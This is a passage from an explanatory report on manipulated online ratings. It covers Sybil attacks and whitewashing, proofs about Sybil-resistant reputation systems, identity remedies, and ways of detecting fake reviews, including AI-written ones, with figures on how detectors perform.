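A better-worded scale helps only if each answer comes from a different person. *Kunai*'s Metacritic score collapsed because the site counted one person's many accounts as many users. This is called a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard such attacks are to prevent when nobody is in charge of issuing identities.

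Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without a company running the system. A user who doesn't trust any single machine might store copies of a file on five. If one machine poses as all five, the extra copies give no protection. A shopper who relies on five reviews by the same person is in much the same position. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the weakness of these networks to their lack of a trusted authority and of control over who joins.

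### Telling identities apart without an authority

Douceur's model assumes, in the defender's favor, that every message arrives and that nobody can break the encryption or forge someone else's identity. But no authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different machine, so a machine must either test newcomers itself or accept those that its existing contacts vouch for.

The only direct way to prove that two identities belong to different machines is to set a task that one machine could not do for both. A tester might send each identity a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing and require the answer within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's power can pass as 50 identities. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of identities by solving the puzzles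 one after another on the same computer.

Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes Sybil attacks worse. Suppose a newcomer needs ten accepted identities to vouch for it. An attacker who gets ten identities accepted can then use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can gain many identities if honest machines do not coordinate their tests. With 10,000 such machines, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten. Each group then vouches for the identity it tested, which gives the attacker 1,000 identities.

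Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can contain Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty machines in the whole system. He proved what goes wrong when these conditions fail, but his claim that no large system can meet them is a judgement. It is fairly safe now that anyone can rent computing power by the hour.

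Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. One storage network that Douceur mentions identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that allocate them. He warned that a proposed privacy feature allowing machines to change addresses would remove much of that protection. Similarly, a website that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

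An authority that issues identities does not by itself prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person receives only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. eBay was such an authority, but its early email checks could not show how many people its accounts represented.

### Many identities at once, or one after another

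*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) distinguishes Sybil attacks, in which an attacker uses many identities at once, from whitewashing, in which the attacker uses one after another. Both threats depend on identities that are easy to create.

A defence against Sybil attacks can be useless against disposable identities, and vice versa. If a site tests all its users at the same moment, it limits how many identities each can hold, but a seller with a bad record can still drop one identity and pass the next test under another. If new sellers must wait six months before listing expensive goods, a seller who drops a bad identity has to wait again, but someone who wants a hundred accounts can wait out the six months with all of them at once.

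### Scores that ignore who is who

Many sites protect their scores by keeping the formula secret. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares this practice to cryptography before it had a formal theory. A stricter test is whether a score would resist false identities even if attackers knew exactly how it worked. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a large class of scores would fail this test.

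They represent a reputation system as a network in which each link shows how much one user trusts another. A reputation function computes scores from the network. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who holds which position, so that two users who swapped all their links would also swap scores. eBay's early score was symmetric because a point from any user counted the same. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives another example, PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it.

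Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score. A function is Sybil-proof in their sense if users can never use false identities to catch up with someone who had ranked above them.

In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose a network has five users, of whom Ana ranks highest and Max lowest. Max creates five false identities and links them to one another exactly as the five real users are linked. The network now consists of two identical halves. Enlarging the network may change all the scores, but a symmetric function must give the real Ana and her copy the same score. Max therefore controls an identity that ties for first place.

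Copying a network of millions of people sounds impractical, and would require the attacker to know who trusts whom. But Loiseau lists a stronger theorem, under which symmetric functions fail even if the attacker may add only one identity. For every such function, there is some network, though not necessarily every network, in which one false account works.

The theorem does not apply to a score that starts from a particular user. Suppose the real Ana wants to know whom to trust, and starts with the people she trusts herself. The copy is identical to her half of the network, but no link leads to it from her half, so the false identities score nothing.

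Some reputation formulas can be manipulated even when they calculate scores from a chosen starting point. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) discusses a version of PageRank that starts from a small set of trusted pages and returns to them at each step with probability ε. An attacker can still multiply a page's score by up to 1/ε, which is nearly sevenfold when ε is 15%.

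### A maximum-flow example

A safer method is to calculate the maximum flow from Ana to each person. This is the most that can be sent through the network from Ana to that person without exceeding the capacity of any link, where a link's capacity is the amount of trust that one person places in the next.

| Link | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Ana to Ben | 5 |
| Ana to Carla | 4 |
| Ben to Dora | 3 |
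| Carla to Dora | 4 |
| Ben to Max | 2 |

Dora can receive 3 units through Ben and 4 through Carla, so her score is 7. Max can receive only 2, because everything that reaches him has to cross Ben's link to him.

Max now creates 100 false identities and gives them links with a capacity of 1,000 to one another and to himself. His score is still 2, because only 2 units of flow can reach him. In general, the maximum flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity whose removal would disconnect them. In this network, removing Ben's link would cut off Max and all the false identities. To raise his score, Max has to win the trust of a real person. If Carla placed 1 unit of trust in him, his score would rise to 3.

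One weakness of this method is that Max may be able to lower someone else's score. Suppose that in another network Max scores 4 and Eve scores 5, but 3 of Eve's units reach her through a link from Max. If he transfers that link to a false identity that nobody trusts, Eve's score falls to 2 and Max overtakes her. Loiseau therefore calls maximum flow "value-sybilproof", because false identities cannot raise a user's score, but not "rank-sybilproof", because they can raise a user's rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as both, which the example with Eve contradicts. Ranking people by the shortest path to them avoids the problem but does not reflect how many people vouch for someone.

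The other weakness is that each of the 100 false identities can also score 2 if Max claims to trust it. A site that weighted each vote by the voter's score would give Max's false identities a total of 200 units of influence. Such a site needs to limit their combined influence.

### Limiting false votes

Tran and colleagues built a system called SumUp that limits false votes by counting all the votes in one calculation. Each vote follows a path of links from the voter to a trusted user, the vote collector, and uses up one unit of capacity on every link in the path. The number of false votes that can be counted therefore depends on the number of "attack edges", the links from honest users to identities that the attacker controls. If each link can carry one vote, an attacker with 20 attack edges can deliver at most 20 votes, however many false identities the attacker has.

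This simple version would also lose most of the honest votes, because a collector with ten links could receive only ten votes, however many people voted. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to the links near the collector. The collector hands out tickets, roughly as many as the votes it needs to gather, and they spread outward through the network. Each link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it. Links the tickets don't reach can carry one vote each, and because attack edges are few, most of them are likely to be among these links.

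SumUp's limit of about one false vote per attack edge holds with high probability but not with certainty, because an attack edge close to the collector could carry many more. Tran and colleagues therefore let the collector report false votes. SumUp then reduces the capacity of the links that carried those votes instead of punishing the identities that cast them, because an attacker could easily replace the identities. It does not reward good votes, because an attacker could earn the reward by voting honestly on items of no interest to them.

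In tests on social networks from YouTube, Flickr and similar sites, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes. Tran and colleagues also applied it to voting records from Digg, where users voted for news stories. It flagged hundreds of suspicious articles that Digg had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, the team estimated that at least half showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

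The limit protects popular items better than obscure ones. Twenty false votes are under 4% of the total if 500 honest people vote, but two-thirds if only ten do. New products and small sellers would remain exposed.

SumUp also depends on trust links being hard to obtain. On a site where people accept friend requests from strangers, an attacker could easily collect attack edges. The limit also applies only to invented people, not to real people who sell their votes. The reviewers that Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook presumably had friends, and so would bring their own links.

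A marketplace may not have a suitable network. Buyers and sellers on eBay rarely dealt with each other twice, and a new buyer has no chain of trusted people leading to most sellers. The site could choose a few trusted users and calculate everyone's score from their viewpoint, but sellers who had never dealt with those users' contacts would struggle to earn a score.

### When users can spend a score

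False identities are more useful in systems where members can exchange a good score for services. In a file-sharing network, for example, a member who uploads files may earn priority for downloads. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, call the scoring rule in such a system an accounting mechanism. Each false member of the network can download files, whereas a website's owner gains little from a high rank for a false site unless that site links to the real one.

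Seuken and Parkes proved that every accounting mechanism with four reasonable properties is open to a Sybil attack:

- Members with no dealings do not affect anyone else's score.
- Members' names make no difference to their scores, once it is settled whose viewpoint the scores represent.
- A single favourable report from a trusted member can be enough to raise a stranger's score.
- Members cannot gain by misreporting their own dealings.

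The proof again relies on two people who look alike. Max uploads files for Ana, who comes to trust him. Kim, an honest newcomer, uploads files for Max. Max reports this, and Ana then serves Kim. Suppose instead that Max invents a member called Sam and reports that Sam uploaded the same files for him. Ana sees the same pattern of links, so she serves Sam, who has done nothing. Seuken and Parkes classed this as a "strongly beneficial" attack, meaning the attacker either receives work without doing any or can increase the return on each unit of work without limit.

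Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this argument, and report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them. The proof did not account for the work Max had to do for Ana before she would believe him. If he uploaded ten files for her and Sam downloads five, Max has so far given more than he has received. The conclusion holds under the added condition that inventing more members alongside Sam never lowers Sam's score. Max can then invent 100 members who download five files each, and receive 500 files for the ten he uploaded.

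By then Seuken and Parkes had already revised the theorem themselves. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), they count the attacker's initial work and prove that unlimited gains are unavoidable if one trusted member can pass that trust on to any number of newcomers. They also describe a mechanism in which, each time Ana serves someone because of a report from Max, she gives less weight to his later reports. This limits Max's gains but doesn't eliminate them. He might send Sam to download ten files, then download the ten that he himself had earned.

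Limits of this kind also affect honest newcomers. Stannat and colleagues propose that all the members who depend on one person's word should together have no more reputation than a single member in that position would have. If Max has honestly introduced five people, they must share what one of them could have had alone. In an earlier paper, Seuken and Parkes suggest recalculating each score with every possible group of up to K members left out in turn, and keeping the lowest result. With K set at 2, someone who can run false identities only from a home and an office internet address cannot make unlimited gains. But a newcomer gets no credit if only two honest members can vouch for them.

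### Starting again under a new name

If accounts are free, someone with a bad record can open a new one instead of using any of these techniques. *Attacks and Defences*, a chapter in an online textbook, presents this practice, called whitewashing, as a consequence of "cheap pseudonyms", a phrase it takes from Friedman and Resnick. Their 2001 paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explains why a market with free identities has to treat newcomers badly.

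A game in Loiseau's slides illustrates the problem. Players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore earns 1 point more in that round than cooperating would.

Cooperation requires much less patience when players have public reputations. If everyone can see everyone else's record and refuses to cooperate with cheats, players have reason to cooperate as long as they value a point in the next round at least half as much as a point now. Without public records, only the victim can punish a cheat, and the two may not meet again for a long time. In a group of 100, players would then have to value a point in the next round at about 99.5% of a point now.

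Free identities let cheaters escape a bad reputation. If players treat newcomers as well as established players, a cheater can take 2 points in every round by returning each time under a new name. A bad record can never hurt a player more than being new does, because anyone whose record is worse than a blank one will switch to a new identity.

Friedman and Resnick's answer to cheats who return under new identities is that newcomers must accept poor treatment from established players. In Loiseau's game, established players would cheat newcomers, who would cooperate anyway. A newcomer then loses 1 point where an established player would have gained 1, so starting again leaves a player 2 points worse off, which outweighs the 1 point gained by cheating. This also reduces the total gain, because two cooperating players create 2 points between them, while an established player and a newcomer create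 only 1. Honest newcomers are treated the same way because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when members of a large population can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they establish a good reputation. There is therefore a rational basis for distrusting newcomers where new identities are free.

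A seller who starts again under a new identity pays dues in the form of lost income. Suppose an established seller earns $100 a month, while a newcomer earns $40 a month for the first six months. Starting again costs the seller $60 a month for six months, or $360, plus any entry fee. Ignoring discounting, cheating is profitable if the one-time gain exceeds that total. With no entry fee, a seller who keeps $500 of customers' money and returns under a new identity comes out $140 ahead.

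An entry fee of $150 would raise the cost of a fresh start to $510 and deter this seller. But honest newcomers would have to pay it too, and someone who expected to earn $120 from only three months of trading would stay away. Friedman and Resnick recognised that a fee lets buyers trust newcomers sooner but excludes people who expect to earn little.

The calculation also assumes that the seller must build the new identity from nothing. If a retiring trader sells an established account for $200, a fresh start costs $200, whatever dues and fees the platform imposes on newcomers. A seller could also build a second account in advance and switch to it after cheating with the first.

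### What the remedies prove, and whom they exclude

Platforms can make identities scarce in several ways, and each proves something different about the person behind an account.

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom it tends to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry fee | The user paid | People who expect to trade little |
| Refundable deposit | The user can do without the money for a while | People without savings |
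| Vouching with liability | An existing member will cover the user's debts | People with no connections |
| Identity check | A named person or company holds the account | People without documents, or with reasons to stay anonymous |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | The user is a human being who has not enrolled before | People who cannot or will not enrol |

Refundable deposits work better against whitewashing than against false votes. Suppose a site takes a $100 deposit for each account and returns it when the account closes. An attacker who opens 1,000 accounts for a month must put up $100,000, but at 5% annual interest that costs only about $417, or 42 cents an account. The deposit deters this attacker only if the site can identify the false accounts and keep their deposits. A seller who cheats customers is easier to catch because the victims complain, which tells the site whose deposit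 to keep. The seller who could gain $500 by cheating would lose money if the deposit were $200, because the lost deposit and the $360 cost of a fresh start would total $560.

Vouching works if the person who vouches has something to lose. Seuken and Parkes point to credit networks, in which members must pay the debts of anyone they vouch for. These networks resist Sybil attacks because members who vouch for their own false identities must pay the debts those identities run up.

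An identity check lets a platform ban a person, not just an account, and gives a cheated customer someone to sue. It fails if one person can register several companies or borrow relatives' documents. It can also discourage honest reports; for example, a patient may not want to review a clinic under a real name. A platform can reduce this problem by checking names privately and displaying pseudonyms, but users then have to trust it to keep the records safe. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority certifying identities has to discover and cancel lost or stolen ones, or thieves will use them.

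Proof of personhood is meant to limit each person to one account without revealing their identity. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version in 2001, which they called free but unreplaceable pseudonyms. An issuer checks that an applicant has not enrolled before, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and then issues a single credential. Encryption prevents the issuer from learning which pseudonym the applicant later uses. A website can recognise the same person on every visit, and so enforce a ban, without knowing that person's name.

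Such a credential shows that two raters are different people, but not that they are independent. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook could each have enrolled honestly and still sold five-star reviews. People could also rent out their credentials, and a false vote would then cost whatever the poorest or least careful holders charged. The number of credentials also doesn't show how many AI agents there are, since one person can run thousands of them, although a credential could tie them all to that person.

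A permanent identity also makes mistakes more serious. If a platform wrongly bans a seller today, the seller can open another account, but a seller with a single lifelong credential would be shut out for good. The platform could let bad records expire after a few years, but cheats would then also get a fresh start after missing those years of trade.

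## How manipulated ratings are detected

Proof that every account belongs to a different person would not expose people who sell their reviews. To find them, platforms and outside researchers look at what the reviews say, when and from which accounts they arrive, and which products share reviewers. Detection makes manipulation less profitable because a seller is more likely to lose the account and because making each fake review look genuine adds to its cost. The added cost ranges from tiny to substantial, depending on which kind of evidence has to be faked.

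### What the text gives away

The simplest sign of a fake review is that someone has posted it before. In 2008 Jindal and Liu searched 5.8 million Amazon reviews for duplicates and near-duplicates (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, 2026). This method still catches some careless fakers. The consumer group Which? found that two reviewers had posted the same French text within two days of each other. In English it read "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

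Fake reviews are harder to detect when their wording is original. In 2011, Ott and colleagues compiled 400 genuine and 400 fake hotel reviews. People did no better than chance at telling them apart, but a program trained on labelled examples was right almost 90% of the time. Such a program can detect small differences in word use that readers miss, provided it was trained on fakes similar to the ones it has to identify.

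Readers are no better at spotting reviews written by language models. For *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) had GPT-4 write restaurant reviews with typos and other human quirks, then asked participants to tell them from human reviews. Participants were right about half the time, even though they were offered money for accuracy. In a second experiment, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*, participants judged 64% of the AI reviews to be human, but only 53% of the human reviews.

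Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether 288 British adults could distinguish real reviews from AI-generated ones, using 50 short reviews of home and kitchen products. Amazon customers wrote half of the reviews, and ChatGPT o1 wrote the rest, told to include about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, recognising 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the AI ones. More confident participants were no more accurate.

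People in this study distrusted glowing reviews, which helped them spot five-star fakes but also led them to reject five-star reviews by real customers. A faker can get around this distrust by adding a small complaint, much as the Singapore broker's software did when it opened some reviews with doubts about the business.

Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven chatbots, including the one that had written the fakes. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Most labeled nearly every review real, and together they caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 scored 50% because it labeled every review real and half of them were.

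### Detectors built for the task

Meng and colleagues concluded that neither people nor machines can distinguish AI reviews from real ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about machines, because they tested dedicated AI-text detectors rather than general chatbots. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews, and had four language models write matching versions. They ran both sets through three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa.

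The table gives their results for Amazon reviews, with ranges covering the four language models. The last column is for GPT-4.1 reviews rewritten by a "humanizer", a tool that alters AI text to evade detectors.

| Detector | Human reviews flagged as AI | AI reviews missed | AI reviews under 50 words missed | Reworked AI reviews missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0–1.5% | 2.5% |
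| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | Rejected some as too short | 8.9% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.5–13.4% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa | 30.6% | 25.5–51% | 13.4–41.8% | 56.5% |

Pangram's results are strong evidence that software can recognise AI-written reviews, though the test conditions somewhat favoured it. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off at the level that worked best on the same texts they used to test it. Their Amazon reviews averaged about 80 words, whereas the 1,000 that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30. Neither team ran these detectors on the 50 reviews that had fooled people.

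Detectors have more trouble when a model imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on text from newer models. The detectors caught almost everything that a model wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of the text when the model had read five passages by one author and copied the style. The passages were about 500 words long and none were reviews, so the rates for reviews could be quite different. But a broker could easily use the same technique, and the one in Singapore already fed a business's existing reviews into its software.

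A detector's high test score may also be a poor guide to how it performs on unfamiliar writing. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a detector on reviews by six language models. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, was 99.98% on similar reviews but dropped on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) likewise reports that the share of AI text its detectors missed varied widely among language models absent from their training data.

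Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not reliably identify fake reviews, because a customer may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest opinion and a paid reviewer may write by hand. Text detection is therefore easy to evade, since the seller needs only a better rewriting tool or a reviewer who can write. Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers who tracked Amazon sellers on Facebook, told Nautilus that many text-based methods work badly because paid reviewers have a strong financial motive to sound authentic.

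### Timing and account history

Sellers usually want results quickly. The median recruiting campaign on Amazon lasted six days, so fake reviews tend to arrive in bursts.

Suppose a product normally gets three reviews a week, arriving at random. It would get ten or more by chance only about once in 900 weeks, so 16 extra reviews in a few days would stand out. It would get six or more by chance about once in 12 weeks, so a patient seller could add three fake reviews a week without attracting much attention.

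Buying fake reviews gradually costs the seller more, however, and delays the higher score. If a product starts with 40 ratings that average 4.3 stars, buying 16 five-star reviews at once raises the average to 4.5. If the seller buys three a week instead, honest ratings that arrive in the meantime pull the average back towards 4.3, so reaching 4.5 takes nine weeks and 27 fake reviews. At the $19.40 per review calculated earlier for a $25 product, the cost rises from about $310 to $524.

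A burst is only a reason to look more closely, because a discount, a television mention or a protest can also cause one. On a large site, some bursts also happen by chance. Among a million products like this one, about 1,100 would get ten or more reviews in any given week without anyone cheating.

An account's history is another clue. Which? found a business on Trustpilot, a site for reviewing companies, with a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. Accounts that had never reviewed another business left 91% of its five-star ratings. Some may have belonged to real customers, since a company that emails every buyer an invitation to review will hear from many people who never review anything else. Comparing the business with similar companies that send invitations would show how unusual 91% is. To avoid this check, a broker has to keep older accounts and make them look active, which takes time and,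 on sites that require a purchase, money.

Manipulators adapt to what platforms monitor. *Online Reputation Fraud Campaign Detection in User Ratings* describes campaigns that target a product early, so that fake ratings dominate its score, and then switch to new accounts for the next attack. An early attack also leaves the platform with little normal activity for comparison. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) surveyed 36 agents who recruit reviewers and 38 of the reviewers, and found that participants had their own theories of how detection works.

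Comparing reviews across sites can expose campaigns that would go undetected on any single site. *Think Outside the Dataset* proposes OneReview, a system that checks a business's reviews on one site against those on other, independent sites. A seller could defeat it by buying reviews on all of them, but that multiplies the cost. The system also has to allow for honest differences between audiences, such as hotels' lower ratings on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

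Review manipulators can be hard to identify from their individual behaviour alone. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, a survey of the field, describes a system called TwoFace, whose developers found that manipulators behaved much like regular users but that their connections with one another were more revealing. The survey also describes "co-bursting", in which several accounts review the same set of products within a short time.

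### Networks of shared reviewers

Twenty people who all review the same kettle, dog lead and phone case look suspicious, even though each of them alone would look like an ordinary shopper. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) used this pattern to find products whose sellers buy reviews, without having to decide which individual reviews are fake.

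They started with the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook study and added 2,714 competitors that appeared in the same search results. The method has four steps:

1. Treat each product as a point in a network, and link two products if at least one person reviewed both.
2. Calculate how closely each product is connected to the others.
3. Show a program 80% of the products, along with which ones recruited reviewers on Facebook, so that it learns what their connections look like.
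4. Ask the program to classify the remaining 20%, and compare its answers with the truth.

The second step uses four measures. A product's degree is the number of reviewers it shares with other products. Its eigenvector centrality is high if it shares reviewers with products that are themselves well connected. PageRank is similar but gives less weight to a link to a product that has many other links. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. If a kettle shares reviewers with three products, those three form three pairs. If two of the pairs also share a reviewer, the kettle's coefficient is 2/3.

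He and colleagues also trained the program on other kinds of evidence about the same products.

| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 79.7% | 16.1% | 82.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 74.8% | 14.2% | 81.1% |
| Words in the reviews | 55.9% | 7.1% | 77.0% |
| Photos | 34.3% | 20.8% | 59.9% |
| Everything together | 83.2% | 11.9% | 86.0% |

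Network evidence identified more review buyers than any other single kind of evidence, but only slightly more than ratings and timing. Combining all the evidence helped only a little, which suggests that the different kinds often point to the same products. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* gives the accuracy as 93%, but that figure matches a different measure in the published paper, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen review buyer above a randomly chosen competitor.

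Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct detections. He et al. knew which sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, but a competitor could have bought reviews elsewhere.

### Why paid reviewers leave clusters

The strongest argument for network evidence is that it is expensive to avoid. Honest reviews come from millions of shoppers, while sellers who buy reviews draw on a much smaller pool of willing people. If two products each take n reviewers at random from a pool of N people, the number they can expect to share is

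n² / N

If two products each have 50 reviewers drawn at random from the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products in a dataset that He and colleagues used, the chance that they share a reviewer is about 1 in 2,400. If both sellers recruit their reviewers from a Facebook group of 16,000 members, the chance is about 1 in 7. Real shoppers do not choose at random, since someone who buys a kettle may well want a toaster, but comparing products in the same category accounts for much of that.

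To leave no clusters, a broker would have to use each reviewer only once. The 23 Facebook groups the researchers observed had at most 368,000 members between them and carried about 13,000 requests a day. Even if each request produced only one review, the groups would run out of new reviewers in 28 days. Constantly recruiting more would be costly, and investigators would notice open recruiting more easily.

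Paid reviewers could instead review many unrelated products to blur the pattern. On Amazon, they would have to buy these products without a refund from the seller for their reviews to count as verified purchases. These reviews would also link honest sellers' products to those of dishonest sellers, making false alarms more likely. He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned products on this evidence, sellers could buy fake reviews for a competitor's product to get it banned.

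A platform may be able to find clusters without a list of known cheats. He and colleagues divided about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups according to their connections and other review data. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the products that their trained program flagged for bought reviews. This is limited evidence that the grouping works, because the program relied on much the same information. A proper test would need independent evidence of which sellers had bought reviews.

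Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, used only public data to look for recruited reviewers. Their method found 92.2% of the reviewers they had independently observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups.

These results are impressive, but the number of false alarms remains uncertain. A method could recover 92.2% of recruited reviewers and still flag many honest ones. The 87 in 100 figure covers only the clearest cases, and accuracy is probably lower further down the list. The known reviewers also came from channels that researchers could observe, and reviewers recruited by a private broker may be harder to find.

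Overgoor and colleagues applied the method to the 2023 edition of a public dataset of Amazon reviews. About one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase fell inside a suspected campaign. The share was nearly one in five for all five-star reviews, so it must have been even higher for those without a verified purchase. Some reviews inside a suspected campaign may be genuine, because a product whose seller buys reviews also has real customers.

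Shared reviewing can also expose real people who sell their votes, but only after they have sold enough reviews to form a pattern. SumUp does not stop these sellers.

### Why a good filter accuses many honest reviewers

A filter can have low error rates and still be wrong about many of the reviews it flags. Suppose a site receives a million reviews, 10% of them fake. A filter that catches 90% of the fakes flags 90,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900,000 genuine reviews, that adds 45,000. A third of the 135,000 flagged reviews are therefore genuine.

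In general, the share of flagged reviews that are fake is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all reviews that are fake, s is the share of fakes that the filter catches, and f is the share of genuine reviews that it wrongly flags. If only 2% of reviews were fake, the same filter would flag 18,000 fakes and 49,000 genuine reviews, and almost three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong.

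Readers might still welcome the filter, because in the first example, removing everything it flags would cut the share of fakes on the site from 10% to 1.2%. But it would also remove the reviews of 45,000 honest customers, and losing reviews would hurt new sellers most.

When a detector is tested on equal numbers of real and fake reviews, its flags look more reliable than they would be where fakes are rare. Kostin and colleagues combined a trained classifier with a search for similar past reviews and a language model that judged doubtful cases. On a balanced set of human and AI-written reviews, 81% of the reviews the system flagged were fake, and it caught 88% of the fakes. On hotel reviews, of which about 10% were fake, only 35% of those it flagged were fake, and it caught only a third of the fakes. Its overall accuracy on the hotel reviews was 86%, while a program that called every review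 genuine would have scored about 90%. The hotel fakes were also of a different kind, so the lower share of fakes explains only part of the drop.

The network method's flags are also less reliable when fewer products have recruited reviewers. More than a third of the products in He and colleagues' data had done so. If only one in 20 products on a site had, and the error rates stayed the same, about 27% of the products their best model flagged would actually have recruited reviewers.

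A platform can reduce false accusations by requiring stronger evidence. Jabarian and Imas suggest that it first choose the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, then set the filter to catch as many fakes as possible within that limit. It could also run a second check on flagged reviews. If that check caught 80% of the fakes among them and wrongly flagged 16% of the genuine reviews, the 135,000 flagged reviews in the example would fall to 79,200, of which only 9% would be genuine. But the platform would miss 28,000 fakes instead of 10,000. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

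### What removal figures leave out

Trustpilot (2026) reported removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. According to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), this was 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted, and automated systems caught more than 90% of the fakes. That percentage covers only the fakes Trustpilot found, since nobody can count the ones it missed. TechInformed reported that the company had removed 4.5 million in 2024. The 73% increase could be due to more fakes, better detection, stricter rules or more mistaken removals.

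Other estimates vary widely:

- Amazon says that fewer than 1% of its reviews are inauthentic, while independent monitors put the share above 20%, according to Communications of the ACM.
- A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake.
- UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 4% to more than 30% across different estimates.

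These figures do not all measure the same thing. Trustpilot counts submitted reviews, including those it removed, while shoppers care about the share of fakes among the reviews still posted. Overgoor and colleagues looked only at five-star reviews, where paid praise is concentrated. A fair comparison would require the same site, period and definition of a fake. Even allowing for these differences, Amazon's figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. Amazon has an interest in a low number, and companies that sell detection services have an interest in a high one.

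The number of removals does not show how many fake reviews remain on a site, even if every removal was correct. If Trustpilot's 7.8 million removals were 90% of the fakes submitted, the site missed about 870,000, and 1.4% of its remaining reviews are fake. If they were half, it missed 7.8 million, and the share is 12.5%.

To estimate how many fake reviews a platform missed, investigators need to find some without relying on its filter. Suppose they identify 1,000 by watching people who recruit fake reviewers, and the platform had already removed 400 of them. The filter then catches about 40% of fakes, so if the platform correctly removed 100,000 reviews, there were about 250,000 fakes in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

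The estimate is accurate only if the platform can catch the fakes that investigators find as easily as it can catch the rest. Reviews from open Facebook groups may not be typical, since careful brokers avoid both investigators and filters. In that case, the true number of fakes would be higher. A platform could help by letting outside researchers examine a random sample of reviews together with private data, such as payment details and reviewers' devices.

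## How platforms and laws deter manipulation

Deleting fake reviews protects later shoppers, but it discourages other sellers from buying them only if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the loss that follows, exceeds the profit from manipulation. For a campaign that would gain $200, the loss has to exceed $2,000 if the chance of detection is 10%, and $20,000 if it is 1%.

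Harsher penalties can only partly make up for poor detection, because a platform cannot take away more than an account is worth to its owner, and a court cannot collect money that a seller has spent or keeps abroad. Harsh penalties also do more damage when an accusation is wrong, as many would be if platforms relied on filters alone.

### What a platform can do

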